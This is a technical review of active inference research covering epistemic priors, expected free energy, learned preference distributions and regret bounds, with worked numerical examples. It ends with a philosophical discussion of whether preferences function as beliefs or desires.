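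MiniGrid DoorKey-8x8 is a larger task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the three-by-three area around it. Nuijten and colleagues ran 100 episodes, with agents planning 20 steps ahead. The agent with epistemic priors and the agent with the planning correction each succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, and the agent with neither succeeded in 4 per cent. They say that exploring for its own sake wasn't needed because the key and door came into view as the agent moved around. They also conclude that the planning correction is necessary for this task, but the agent with epistemic priors did equally well without it.

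The standard implementations couldn't run on DoorKey because they have to list every state and observation. Even in the small T-maze, a full table of the posterior needed 180,256 numbers. For the other two environments, Nuijten and colleagues split the posterior into one set of factors per time step, so its size grew linearly with the planning horizon instead of exponentially.

### From two objectives to one

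This work followed earlier attempts to plan by message passing, in which each factor of a model exchanges partial results with its neighbours until the beliefs settle. Koudahl and colleagues (2023) and van de Laar and colleagues (2024) used ordinary free energy for the past and subtracted an information term for the future. Their agents sought information, but the programmer had to supply two different calculations for each kind of factor. De Vries and colleagues considered this inelegant and introduced the epistemic priors so that one objective would cover everything.

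In the preprint, the ambiguity prior wrongly penalised all uncertainty about an observation, including uncertainty that existed only because the agent didn't know the parameters. Suppose a cue reveals which of two equally likely arms holds the reward. Its ambiguity and novelty were both 0.693 nats, so they cancelled, and the cue scored the same as a blank wall, which has zero for both. The published version measures ambiguity with the parameters known, so the cue's ambiguity is zero and it scores 0.693 nats better than the wall.

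*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, from November 2025, starts from the preprint's priors and identifies the cancellation. It proves that a single prior can replace the two priors concerned with observations. This prior rewards observations that are predictable once both state and parameters are known. The paper also derives a message-passing scheme, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of states, which is a serious limitation for large problems.

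The T-maze experiment doesn't isolate novelty either, because every location except the cue gave random signals. An agent that only disliked unpredictable observations would also have gone to the cue. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* separates the two motives. It rewrites the epistemic priors as entropy terms and adds the planning correction:

$$F_C + \sum_t \Big[\,2H(o_t|s_t,\theta) - H(s_t|s_{t-1},a_t) - H(o_t|s_t) + H(a_t|s_{t-1})\Big]$$

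where F_C is the free energy with the preference alone and *a* is an action. The last term is the planning correction, and the other three come from the epistemic priors.

The paper compares this joint objective with an earlier scheme that alternates between updating the posterior and recomputing the priors. Both succeeded in about 96 per cent of Frozen Lake episodes, where a scan makes all later observations more reliable. In RockSample, an agent must decide which of three rocks are worth collecting, and checking a rock gives only one noisy reading. With the joint objective, the agent collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks and earned an average reward of 4.01. With the alternating scheme, it collected none and walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the success rate was 40.7 per cent with the joint objective and 5.0 per cent with the alternating scheme.

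These results show that novelty matters in tasks where a sensing action improves only one observation. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the agent needs a joint objective to capture novelty, because the alternating scheme also left out the novelty prior.

### An agent that learns its own sensors and actions

The parameters in these experiments took a few known values, such as left or right. In October 2026, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* extended the approach to agents that must learn the whole likelihood mapping or the whole transition matrix. The agent stores its beliefs about these matrices as Dirichlet distributions, which work like counts of how often each outcome has occurred.

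Modellers usually simplify the arithmetic by treating beliefs about the matrices as independent of beliefs about future states and observations. An imagined observation then can't change what the agent believes about the matrices, so novelty is exactly zero. The new method gives each future time step its own copy of the agent's current beliefs. An imagined observation adds one count to the local copy, so the agent can measure how much it would learn. Only real observations change the stored counts. However, the method overstates the novelty of a second imagined visit to the same unknown place, because it counts as much as the first. The agent limits this error by replanning after every step.

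The extension adds an epistemic prior that rewards learning about transitions and retains the planning correction, H(a_t|s_{t−1}). Two grid worlds tested it. In the first, a short route to the goal ran through fog, where the agent's observations were ambiguous, and a longer route let it identify its position at every step. The agents had to learn how their sensors worked:

| Objective, average over 5 runs of 100 episodes | Goals reached |
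|---|---|
| Full objective | 95.8 |
| Preference and planning correction | 81.4 |
| Preference only | 47.4 |
| Full objective without novelty | 0 |

Without the novelty term, the agent still avoided ambiguity, and every place it hadn't visited looked maximally ambiguous. As a result, it bumped into the wall beside the start in all 500 episodes. An ambiguity penalty can prevent exploration when the agent hasn't yet learned how its sensors work.

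In the second world, the agent had to learn how its actions worked. It could take a route that succeeded half the time or a safe detour through doors it had never used. The agent with the full objective took the detour in all 300 episodes, and the agent with only the preference and planning correction never did. This is less convincing evidence of a drive to learn, because the full agent also always took the detour when the experiment prevented it from learning. Another term in its objective favored uncertain outcomes, and the doors were the most uncertain option.

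### In what sense are they priors?

Unlike ordinary priors, the epistemic priors depend on the posterior Q and change as inference proceeds. Gottwald and Braun raised this difficulty about putting expected free energy into the prior over policies. Nuijten and colleagues describe the task as a fixed-point problem, in which the agent looks for a posterior that minimises free energy under priors computed from that same posterior.

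There are two ways to do this, and they aren't equivalent. The agent can hold the priors fixed, update its beliefs, recompute the priors and repeat until nothing changes, in which case the priors behave like ordinary priors during each update. Or it can substitute the formulas for the priors into the free energy and minimise the whole expression at once. The priors are then just terms in the objective, as in the entropy formula above.

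The second procedure needs the priors to be unnormalised. Rescaling them to sum to one adds a term to the free energy that depends on Q, although Nuijten and colleagues call it a constant. In the earlier gamble, A has a good or a terrible outcome with equal probability, and B always has a medium outcome. Normalising ε(π) over these two actions adds 1.099 nats if the agent believes A's two outcomes are equally likely, and 0.693 nats if it is sure how A will turn out. An agent that minimises everything jointly would therefore have another reason to become overconfident.

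### Do the predictions stay unbiased?

Using the same preferences as before, the gamble gives the following results under each treatment of the priors:

| Treatment | Belief that A would go well | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the priors fixed during each update | 0.99995 | 0.576 |
| Minimise everything jointly | 0.993 | 0.579 |
| Minimise jointly, with the planning correction | 0.993 | 1 |
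| Keep the true transition probabilities | 0.5 | 0.035 |

Holding the priors fixed reproduces conditioning on success. The prior ε(π) changes the weight of a whole policy but not the agent's beliefs about what will happen under it, so the agent forms those beliefs by multiplying the ordinary forecast by the preference. Joint minimisation reproduces generalised free energy, because the agent again minimises risk plus complexity. The agent therefore still has misplaced confidence in the coin under both treatments.

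Joint minimisation can also distort the agent's model of the sensor. In state 1 of the two-signal world, the sensor gives signal 1 with probability 0.6. If the agent predicts this correctly, the complexity is zero and the ambiguity is 0.673 nats. If it assumes that signal 1 is certain, the complexity is −ln 0.6, or 0.511 nats, and the ambiguity is zero. The second total is lower, so the agent plans as if its unreliable sensor were perfect. The joint objective in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* has the same minimum when the agent knows the parameters. Holding the priors fixed avoids this particular error.

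Nuijten and colleagues discuss over-optimistic inference as a known problem with other methods, but the objective they propose contains no correction for it. Their T-maze shows how large the effect can be. They made each arm e² (about 7.4) times as desirable when it held the reward. When the objective includes this preference but no epistemic priors, exact inference makes an agent that plans to go left 88 per cent confident that the reward is on the left. Agents with that objective found the reward 48 per cent of the time.

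None of the experiments offers a tempting gamble with a possible disastrous outcome. Movement in the T-maze is deterministic. On the best route through the Reactivity Maze, chance decides only where the agent lands after the cue, and with the knob at its maximum the agent can reach the goal from any of those places. In the detour experiment, the planning correction was enough to make an agent that knew the transition probabilities avoid a gamble, but the alternative was a certain route to the same goal, which even a risk-seeking agent would choose.

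The bias doesn't spread to the agent's beliefs about the present. In all these schemes, the agent interprets real observations with the predictive model alone and discards the augmented model after each round of planning. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* also stops imagined outcomes from changing the agent's beliefs about the parameters during planning. An agent that takes the gamble and loses will correctly see that it has lost and will learn nothing false about the coin. But it will take the gamble again, because it will plan with the same preference and still be free to assume good luck.

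A modeller can remove that freedom by applying Levine's restriction to the sensor probabilities as well as the transitions. The agent then chooses B in the gamble, as in the last row of the table. If policies are fixed sequences, the epistemic priors also become ordinary priors, since the agent can calculate them before comparing policies. But B(π) is then zero, which leaves the usual softmax of expected free energy. The single minimisation still has an advantage when the agent optimises a state-dependent policy, because it lets the agent plan to react to what happens without assuming that what happens will be good.

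## Is a preference distribution a utility function, and can it be learned?

The planners described so far all get their preferences from a modeller. Modellers often start with a reward function, because most test environments come with one, and convert it into a preference distribution:

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\beta R(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta R(o')}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln C(o) = \beta R(o) - \text{constant}$$

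R is the reward, and β sets how strongly the agent weights it. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe using a reward as a way to avoid the difficulty of matching a distribution over preferred observations when those observations are high-dimensional, such as images.

Log preference is a reward, up to a constant, but an active inference agent doesn't always use it as a utility maximiser would. Doubling every utility doesn't change a utility maximiser's choice, because the same option still has the highest average utility. But doubling every reward turns a preference distribution of (0.8, 0.2) into (0.94, 0.06), and an active inference agent may then choose differently.

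### Matching and maximising

Suppose an agent observes every outcome without noise and has a preference distribution of (0.8, 0.2) over two outcomes. One policy always produces outcome 1. The other produces outcome 1 with probability 0.8 and outcome 2 with probability 0.2.

| In nats | Outcome 1 always | Outcome 1 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.223 | −0.500 |
| Entropy of the outcomes | 0 | 0.500 |
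| Risk | 0.223 | 0 |
| Risk if every reward is doubled | 0.061 | 0.115 |

An agent that maximises expected log preference chooses the first policy. An agent that minimises risk chooses the second, which matches its preferences exactly. The difference comes from an entropy term, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write out explicitly:

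$$\text{risk} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln C(o)\big] - H\big(Q(o|\pi)\big)$$

Ambiguity is zero here, so expected free energy equals risk, and the second policy's unpredictability lowers it by 0.500 nats. When the same 80/20 split came from a noisy sensor, ambiguity cancelled this reduction and expected free energy favoured the reliable option. The agent therefore accepts randomness in the world but not in its senses. The other form of expected free energy counts the 0.500 nats as information gain, because the agent learns how each random event turned out.

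The two criteria agree when the outcome forecasts for all policies have the same entropy. In a deterministic world, every forecast has zero entropy, so the policy with the lowest risk also has the highest expected reward. The criteria also agree when β is large enough for differences in expected reward to outweigh differences in entropy. In the example, the ranking by risk reverses at a β of about 1.8. With *n* possible outcomes, entropies can differ by at most ln *n*, so the agent is sure to maximise expected reward once β times the smallest gap in expected reward between policies exceeds ln *n*.

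Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β goes to infinity, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. In practice, β has to be large but finite, because the limiting distribution gives zero probability to everything except the best outcomes, so any policy that might lead to another outcome would have infinite risk.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large β, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. The guarantee doesn't extend to several steps because the scheme chooses a fixed sequence of actions, which can't respond to what happens along the way. Sophisticated Inference works backwards from the last decision to find the best action for each situation, and in the same limit it is guaranteed to maximise reward over any finite number of steps.

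### Comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy

When the agent can't see the state directly, the usual benchmark is the Bayes-optimal policy. This policy picks the action with the highest expected total reward for each belief the agent might hold, taking into account what the agent will later observe. It explores without an exploration bonus because information can lead to reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asks how far an agent that minimises expected free energy falls short of this policy.

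Wei treats the agent's belief as the state of a decision problem, which makes three planners comparable:

| Planner | Future beliefs during planning | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Change with each imagined observation | Reward |
| Open-loop | Ignore future observations | Reward |
| Standard expected free energy | Ignore future observations | Log preference plus information gain |

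All three update their beliefs when real observations arrive. The open-loop planner undervalues gathering information because it plans as though future observations will not change its beliefs. Wei proves an upper bound on the value it misses at each step, and this bound increases with the information gain. A bonus for information gain can therefore compensate for this missed value.

The main theorem limits each agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not following the Bayes-optimal policy:

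$$\text{open-loop regret} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(K+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I$$

$$\text{expected free energy regret} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(K+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I - \frac{K+1}{1-\gamma}\,I$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and R_max is the largest reward magnitude. *I* is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy, ε measures how poor that policy's actions look to the agent, and K limits how much more often the agent meets any situation than the Bayes-optimal policy does. The second bound is lower by the last term.

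A lower upper bound doesn't prove that the regret itself is lower, and the assumptions are strong. One is that ε is no larger for the expected free energy agent than for the open-loop agent, which is part of what a reader would want proved. Another is that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. An observation can't provide more information than the natural logarithm of the number of possible observations, so there must be at least eight possible observations. The two-signal world doesn't meet this assumption because its maximum is 0.693 nats.

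Wei calls the bounds conservative, and in some cases they are too loose to rule anything out. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and expected log preferences between −3 and 0, no policy can lose more than 60 in total. Under the theorem's assumptions, the open-loop bound is then at least 4,560 and the expected free energy bound at least 4,480. The theorem supports Wei's explanation of what the information bonus is for, but it doesn't show that the bonus brings an agent close to optimal behaviour.

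The explanation also depends on how the agent computes its forecast. The standard method predicts each future step separately. In an appendix, Wei shows that if the agent instead uses the joint distribution over whole sequences of states, expected free energy becomes a version of QMDP, an older approximation. QMDP plans as if the agent will observe the state from the next step onwards, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

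#### The price of information

If we divide expected free energy by β, the agent maximises reward plus 1/β times information gain. The scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary for a utility maximiser, therefore sets how much reward the agent will give up for a nat of information. Wei's theorem also assumes that the preferences are strong enough for the reward gained from an observation to outweigh the fall in what remains to be learned.

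The information bonus can distract an agent because it is largest when the agent knows least. In an ordinary decision problem, a more certain belief is generally worth more, but Wei proves that the bonus shifts the agent's immediate reward towards favoring less certain beliefs.

Sophisticated Inference makes the problem worse because it already accounts for what the agent will learn and how it will respond. In the earlier example where looking helped the agent choose its next action, looking was worth about 0.55 nats in preferred outcomes. A planner that includes this gain and also receives the information bonus counts another 0.693 nats for the same observation, so it may sacrifice too much to get it. Wei proposes raising β, which reduces the bonus relative to the reward.

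### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Even with a reward function, the modeller must still decide how sharply to concentrate the preferences and whether to change them over time. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* tests both choices. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one state, and a soft goal spreads it over several. With goal shaping, each time step has its own preference distribution, so the modeller can set a series of intermediate goals.

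The task was to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left to the bottom right corner. The agents could see where they were, but they had to learn what each action did and had no record of the actions they had taken. They chose among 256 sequences of four moves, six of which led to the goal. Soft goals gave more probability to tiles nearer the target. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes:

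| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, unshaped | A sharp drop at about episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | A smaller drop at about episode 50, then similar success, but slightly less overall |

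The study reports that unshaped agents reached the goal 15 per cent of the time with soft goals and 14.2 per cent with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. The goal is four moves away and an episode has five steps, so the maximum would be 20 per cent, and the agents would have succeeded in roughly 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With ten agents of each kind in one small grid, that difference is too small to favour soft goals in general.

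The unshaped agents had a more interesting problem. They often gave a lower risk to policies that failed than to policies that reached the goal. The failing policies were ones they had rarely tried, so their forecasts for them were spread over many tiles. A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. The agent knows one route to the goal perfectly and knows nothing about another policy, so it considers all nine tiles equally likely at every step:

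| Total over four steps, in nats | Known route to the goal | Untried policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise under the preferences | 13.90 | 16.41 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 0 | 8.79 |
| Risk | 13.90 | 7.62 |

The known route has a high risk because the agent spends three of the four steps on tiles it doesn't want. Expected log preference still ranks the policies correctly, but risk doesn't, because the agent's ignorance lowers it just as real randomness did in the 80/20 example. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* describes the effect as an implicit drive to explore, and trying a policy with uncertain outcomes does teach the agent where it leads.

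With hard, shaped goals, the preferred tile changes at each step. A route that follows the intermediate goals has a total risk of 0.33 nats, so it scores better than the untried policy. Soft, shaped goals work less well because a known route in a deterministic grid puts the agent on one tile at a time, which cannot match a preference spread over several tiles. In that condition, the risks of all policies were between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between those that succeeded and those that failed.

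In this calculation, softer goals don't stop unshaped agents from overrating unfamiliar policies, although the study suggests them for that purpose. If each extra move from the goal divides a tile's preferred probability by *e* (about 2.7), the known route has a risk of 9.26 nats and the untried policy 2.47, a slightly wider gap than with the hard goal. The credit for ignorance is 8.79 nats with either goal, and softening the preferences mostly weakens the opposing penalty for ending up away from the goal.

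The agents coped partly because they added up the probabilities of all the policies that began with each action and took the action with the highest total, instead of following the single most probable policy. Several of the six good routes could then have a higher combined probability than one overrated bad route.

Shaping also had a drawback. The shaped agents settled on one route, while the unshaped agents found all six and learned more about what their actions did. The study suggests, but didn't test, that this would help the unshaped agents if a path were blocked. A modeller who writes hard, shaped preferences has already solved the task, so the preference distribution contains a plan as well as a goal.

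### Learning preferences by counting

An agent could instead learn its preferences. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, propose a method called Pepper, which stores a count *d* for each state or outcome. The agent first learns a model of its environment, which the researchers then freeze. After each later episode, it adds to the count of whatever it encountered:

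$$d_i \;\leftarrow\; d_i + \alpha\, s_i, \qquad C_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Here *s* records how often state *i* occurred, and α is a learning rate. The formula for C gives the average preference, but Pepper samples preferences from the distribution that the counts define.

With α = 1, an agent that starts with counts of (1, 1) and sees outcome 1 nine times ends with counts of (10, 1) and preferences of about (0.91, 0.09). A statistician predicting the next outcome from the same starting counts and observations would give the same probabilities. If the agent had seen outcome 2 nine times instead, it would prefer outcome 2 just as strongly.

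Sajid and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake without its rewards. When the map stayed the same, agents with learned preferences over states kept to a small area and grew more confident that they preferred it. They explored most widely when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they developed a preference for two locations and headed straight for one of them.

The second environment was a simulated three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles and grey walls. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started beside one stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the counts for grey walls built up, the small number of possible states, and the accuracy of the agents' predictions. The update rule included no test of whether walls were worth preferring.

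#### Does the agent still have a goal?

In the short run, a learned preference differs from a forecast because it averages over everything the agent has encountered, whereas a forecast concerns a particular policy. An agent with preferences of (0.91, 0.09) can predict that one policy will lead to outcome 2 and choose another policy for that reason.

In the long run, the agent's behaviour supplies the evidence for its own preferences. Suppose it has full control over which of two outcomes occurs and starts with a count of 1 for each. If it maximises expected log preference, the first outcome it happens to see raises that outcome's count to 2, and it then pursues that outcome for ever. If it matches its preferences instead, it produces each outcome with probability equal to its current preference for it. Its counts then behave like a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn is returned along with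 another of the same colour. The preference for outcome 1 eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

An agent that learns its preferences by averaging over the outcomes it observes can fail to get the outcomes it prefers at first, but if it keeps failing, its preferences will shift toward the outcomes it does get. Defining preferences as a steady-state density also ties them to the outcomes the agent usually gets, but in that case the modeller does the averaging.

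Larger starting counts slow this down. After nine sightings of outcome 2, an agent that began with counts of (8, 2) has a preference of 0.42 for outcome 1, while one that began with (80, 20) still has 0.73. But the goal then comes from whoever set the starting counts. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a specified reward, "we forego control over the agent's behaviour". They advise against using the method where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone first establishes precise preferences under supervision.

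### Learning from experts and rewards

The same counting rule gives a different result when the counts come from someone else. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021), by Shin, Kim and Hwang, takes experts as the source of an agent's preferences. Suppose an expert obtains outcome 1 nine times, while the agent, left to itself, obtains it once in ten attempts. Starting both sets of counts at (1, 1) gives:

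| Source of preferences | Preference | Agent's forecast for its usual behaviour | Risk, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own experience | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.17, 0.83) | 0 |
| The expert's outcomes | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.17, 0.83) | 1.56 |

The agent that learns from the expert has a reason to change its behaviour, and more experience of its own failures doesn't remove that reason.

Counting an expert's outcomes can still mislead, because people spend time in states that they only pass through. An agent that counted where a commuter spends time might learn to prefer traffic jams. To learn an expert's preferences from behavior, the agent also has to assume something about the expert's beliefs, because the same behavior can fit different preferences if the beliefs differ. Wei cites the complete class theorem for this. On one reading of it, any choices are optimal for any reward function, given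 suitable prior beliefs.

A reward signal separates how desirable an outcome is from how often it occurs. Suppose an agent sees outcome 1 nine times, each time with a reward of 0, and outcome 2 once, with a reward of 1. Counting gives outcome 2 a preference of 0.17. If the agent instead learns the reward for each outcome and converts the rewards to preferences with β = 2, outcome 2 has a preference of 0.88, and seeing outcome 1 another hundred times doesn't change this preference.

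The agent has to treat the reward signal as a measure of value. Pepper can learn preferences over rewards, but it handles a reward like any other observation and counts how often each reward occurs. In FrozenLake, neutral tiles covered most of the map, so its learned preferences favoured the neutral reward.

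## Is a preference in active inference a belief or a desire?

An agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes calculates them the same way it calculates its expectations. Friston and his collaborators describe preferences as beliefs even when a modeller fixes them in advance. Several philosophers and psychologists object that wanting something and expecting it are different states, and that a theory of action needs both.

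Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire calls for a change in the world. If a woman believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none, she should drop the belief. If she wanted there to be milk, finding none is no reason to stop wanting it, though it may be a reason to go to the shop. According to the Humean theory of motivation, belief alone never moves anyone to act.

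### Can a prediction do the work of a desire?

Active inference belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces the error by either revising the prediction or acting. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in "Beyond Desire?" (2020) that such a brain needs no separate desires. In Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum's summary of his view in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, someone who wants coffee predicts, contrary to fact, that they are already drinking it. The mismatch with their senses creates an error, which they remove by making coffee. The precision of the prediction determines how strongly it drives them. *Born to Act*, a preprint, also argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary.

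Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, grant that active inference could unite psychology with the rest of biology, since even a birch tree behaves as though it had a model of its surroundings. But they argue that one state can't represent both that a person's hand is at their side and that they want it on a mug. In these models, giving more precision to a prediction means giving less to sensory evidence, so a prediction strong enough to move the hand can't easily be corrected by evidence about where the hand is. Yet people watch their own movements and correct a reach when something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same objection about speech.

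The animal with the 37-degree setpoint shows how far this objection holds. When its sensor reads 35 and sensory precision is nine times prior precision, it estimates its temperature at 35.2 degrees. The model contains both the setpoint and the estimate, so it can represent being cold while aiming to be warm. But the estimate depends on the setpoint. If the setpoint rises to 39 while the sensor still reads 35, the estimate rises to 35.4, so the animal believes it is warmer only because its goal has changed.

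Yon and colleagues also cite clinical evidence. People with a drug addiction may expect no pleasure from the drug and still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases show that a single prediction isn't enough to explain such urges, but the urge could still be a prediction, because a defender of Clark could posit one prediction of taking the drug and another of enjoying it.

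Junker and colleagues raise a further difficulty about learning, which they take from the philosopher Colin Klein. A hungry creature could remove its prediction error by ceasing to predict that it will eat, so the prediction has to be hard to revise. But a creature that learns its water is contaminated should stop predicting that it will drink when thirsty. The prediction would have to stay fixed through long periods of thirst and still change as soon as the creature learns about the water.

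Clark answers that precision shifts with the situation. Junker and colleagues reply that this shift must then be explained without assuming a little agent inside the agent that adjusts precision. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that feelings adjust it. The body must keep its core temperature between about 36.5 and 37.5 degrees, so any departure from that range feels bad and automatically receives high precision. They acknowledge that biological needs can't explain thrill-seekers, and they extend the account to habits and skills. But a feeling that marks things as good or bad for the creature is already close to what a Humean means by a desire.

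### Leaving the dark room

In a 2022 article in *Synthese*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer distinguish active inference models of motor control, which need not contain desires, from models of decision-making, in which agents score policies. These models have terms for what the agent wants and how strongly it wants it. Junker and colleagues draw a similar line between "optimistic" predictive processing, where a prediction that resists revision drives action, and "preference" predictive processing, which they trace to the introduction of expected free energy in 2015.

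The standard test case is the dark room, where an agent can predict everything it will see. An agent that only wants to avoid prediction errors should shut itself in one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual reply that surprise is relative to a model, and most agents would find such confinement highly surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room, although a bat might. These replies work only if "expect" refers to the agent's preferences, because someone locked in a dark room for a month expects to see darkness tomorrow.

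Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer illustrate their argument with simulations of an agent in a dark room. A simple calculation shows why such an agent could have more than one reason to leave. Suppose it will see darkness if it stays. If it leaves, it will find either food or bare ground, with equal probability. Each observation identifies the state, so ambiguity is zero. The three agents below have identical forecasts:

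| Preferences over darkness, food and bare ground | Expected free energy of staying, in nats | Expected free energy of leaving, in nats | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.405 | Leave |
| Hungry: (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 1.609 | 0.636 | Leave |
| Bat-like: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.223 | 1.609 | Stay |

The indifferent agent leaves only to find out what is outside, which gives it 0.693 nats of information. The hungry agent would leave even without that information gain, because its expected log preference is higher outside (−1.330) than inside (−1.609). An agent that minimised its expected surprise under the forecast alone would stay, because its expected surprise would be zero inside and 0.693 nats outside.

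The dark room returns if the preferences come from the agent's own predictions. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), which describes a learning agent based on active inference, tries this as a way to make the agent seek transitions it can predict. The preference distribution is the agent's forecast averaged over the actions it usually takes:

$$C(s') = \sum_a P(a)\,P(s'|a)$$

Here *a* is an action and *s′* is the next state. The published version of *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* shows that expected free energy then equals the information gained about the next state by knowing the action, so minimising it favours the least informative action. For example, an agent that stays in the dark room nine times out of ten has preferences of (0.9, 0.1) for being inside and outside. Staying has an expected free energy of 0.105 nats, and leaving has one of 2.303. With a precision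 parameter of 2, the agent now stays 98.8 per cent of the time, and recalculating its preferences strengthens the habit further.

The paper's remedy is to change the sign of the scaling parameter in the rule that selects actions, so that the agent seeks informative actions. Any positive value would still favour the lowest score. In effect, the designer has to reverse the agent's goal because the goal was a copy of its expectations.

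### What "belief" means in these papers

Despite this debate, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, write that preferred outcomes "are prior beliefs". In this literature, a belief is any probability distribution over states, outcomes or actions. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, define prior beliefs as probability densities. The agent need not be aware of such a belief or regard it as true.

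A preference distribution is a belief in the technical sense that it is a probability distribution, but this doesn't determine its direction of fit. Junker and colleagues argue that direction of fit depends on how the agent uses the distribution.

In the 2025 paper by Friston and colleagues, capital C confusingly stands for the agent's prior over its own possible paths, and lower-case *c* stands for its preferences. The preferences enter the generative model only through expected free energy, which helps to set the prior over paths. The likelihood mapping from hidden states to observations is separate and doesn't contain *c*.

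A stronger reading is that the agent really does expect to get what it prefers. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their 2022 textbook, as quoted by Junker and colleagues, that expected free energy gives the agent "an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences". The two-signal world is a counterexample if we take this literally. The agent's preference for signal 1 is 0.8, but its predicted probability of that signal, averaged over its two policies, is only 0.54. The agent would contradict itself if it believed both figures in the ordinary sense.

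But the agent's belief about what it will do is an ordinary belief, and it reflects the agent's preferences. The agent predicts that it will move with probability 0.524, which is accurate because it picks its policy with that probability. If the preference changes, so does the prediction. The claim that preferences are beliefs is therefore not quite right, but preferences do shape the agent's beliefs about its own actions.

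### Four tests

A preference distribution can work like a belief or a desire, depending on how the agent uses it. Four questions distinguish ordinary beliefs from ordinary desires, and the answers for active inference vary with the formulation. In the table, "predictions" means what the agent expects each policy to lead to.

| | Do observations revise it? | Does it affect inference about the present? | Can it change while predictions stay fixed? | Does the agent act to make it true? |
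|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Ordinary desire | Not directly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Setpoint in a single biased model | Yes, unless fixed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate C with expected free energy | No | Not if the agent remembers its actions | Yes | Yes |
| Separate C learned by counting | Yes | As in the row above | Yes, until new counts change it | Yes |
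| C multiplied into the model of the future | No | No | No | Yes, but it also distorts its predictions |
| Steady-state density | It follows behaviour | Yes, as the generative model | No | True by definition |

#### Revision by evidence

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and lives in an entirely blue world. It learns to predict blue everywhere, but its preference for red doesn't change. If its preferences are (0.9, 0.1) for red and blue, every policy ends up with a risk of about 2.3 nats, and the agent remains dissatisfied however much it learns.

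An agent with fixed preferences can still learn to avoid contaminated water. Suppose its preference distribution assigns 0.90 to being well, 0.02 to being ill and 0.08 to being thirsty. While it believes that drinking will make it well, drinking scores 0.105 nats and abstaining scores 2.526. Once it learns that the water will make it ill, the score for drinking rises to 3.912, above the score for abstaining, so it abstains. Only its transition probabilities have changed. Klein says that the creature updates its desires, but here it has only learned a fact about how to satisfy them.

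A change in what the agent wants for its own sake, such as a new taste in food, needs another rule. Counting how often each outcome occurs is a poor rule, because it makes common outcomes desirable. In *Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019), a simulated agent learned its preferences from what it observed, and after five trials it went straight to a hole. Junker and colleagues argue that beliefs and preferences will converge if the same evidence revises both by the same rule, and that an agent needs a separate way of learning values to avoid this.

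#### Inference about the present

With expected free energy, the agent normally interprets a signal using its likelihood mapping, its transition probabilities and its memory of what it did, none of which contain C. But if the agent in the two-signal world has forgotten whether it moved or stayed, it can use as evidence its prior over policies, which depends on C. If it prefers signal 1, it probably moved, which gives state 1 a probability of 0.71 before any signal arrives, compared with 0.69 if it prefers signal 2.

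So a preference can affect belief about the present even when C is outside the predictive model. This reasoning is sound, unlike the error in the single biased model, because an agent that knows its own preferences has some evidence about what it did.

#### Changing the preference alone

The three agents in the dark room had different preferences and identical forecasts, so expected free energy passes this test. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* separates the two more sharply, with one model for prediction and another for preferences. These models can be of different types. In one illustration, the prediction model includes the agent's actions, while the preference model is a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of hidden states and their observations without actions.

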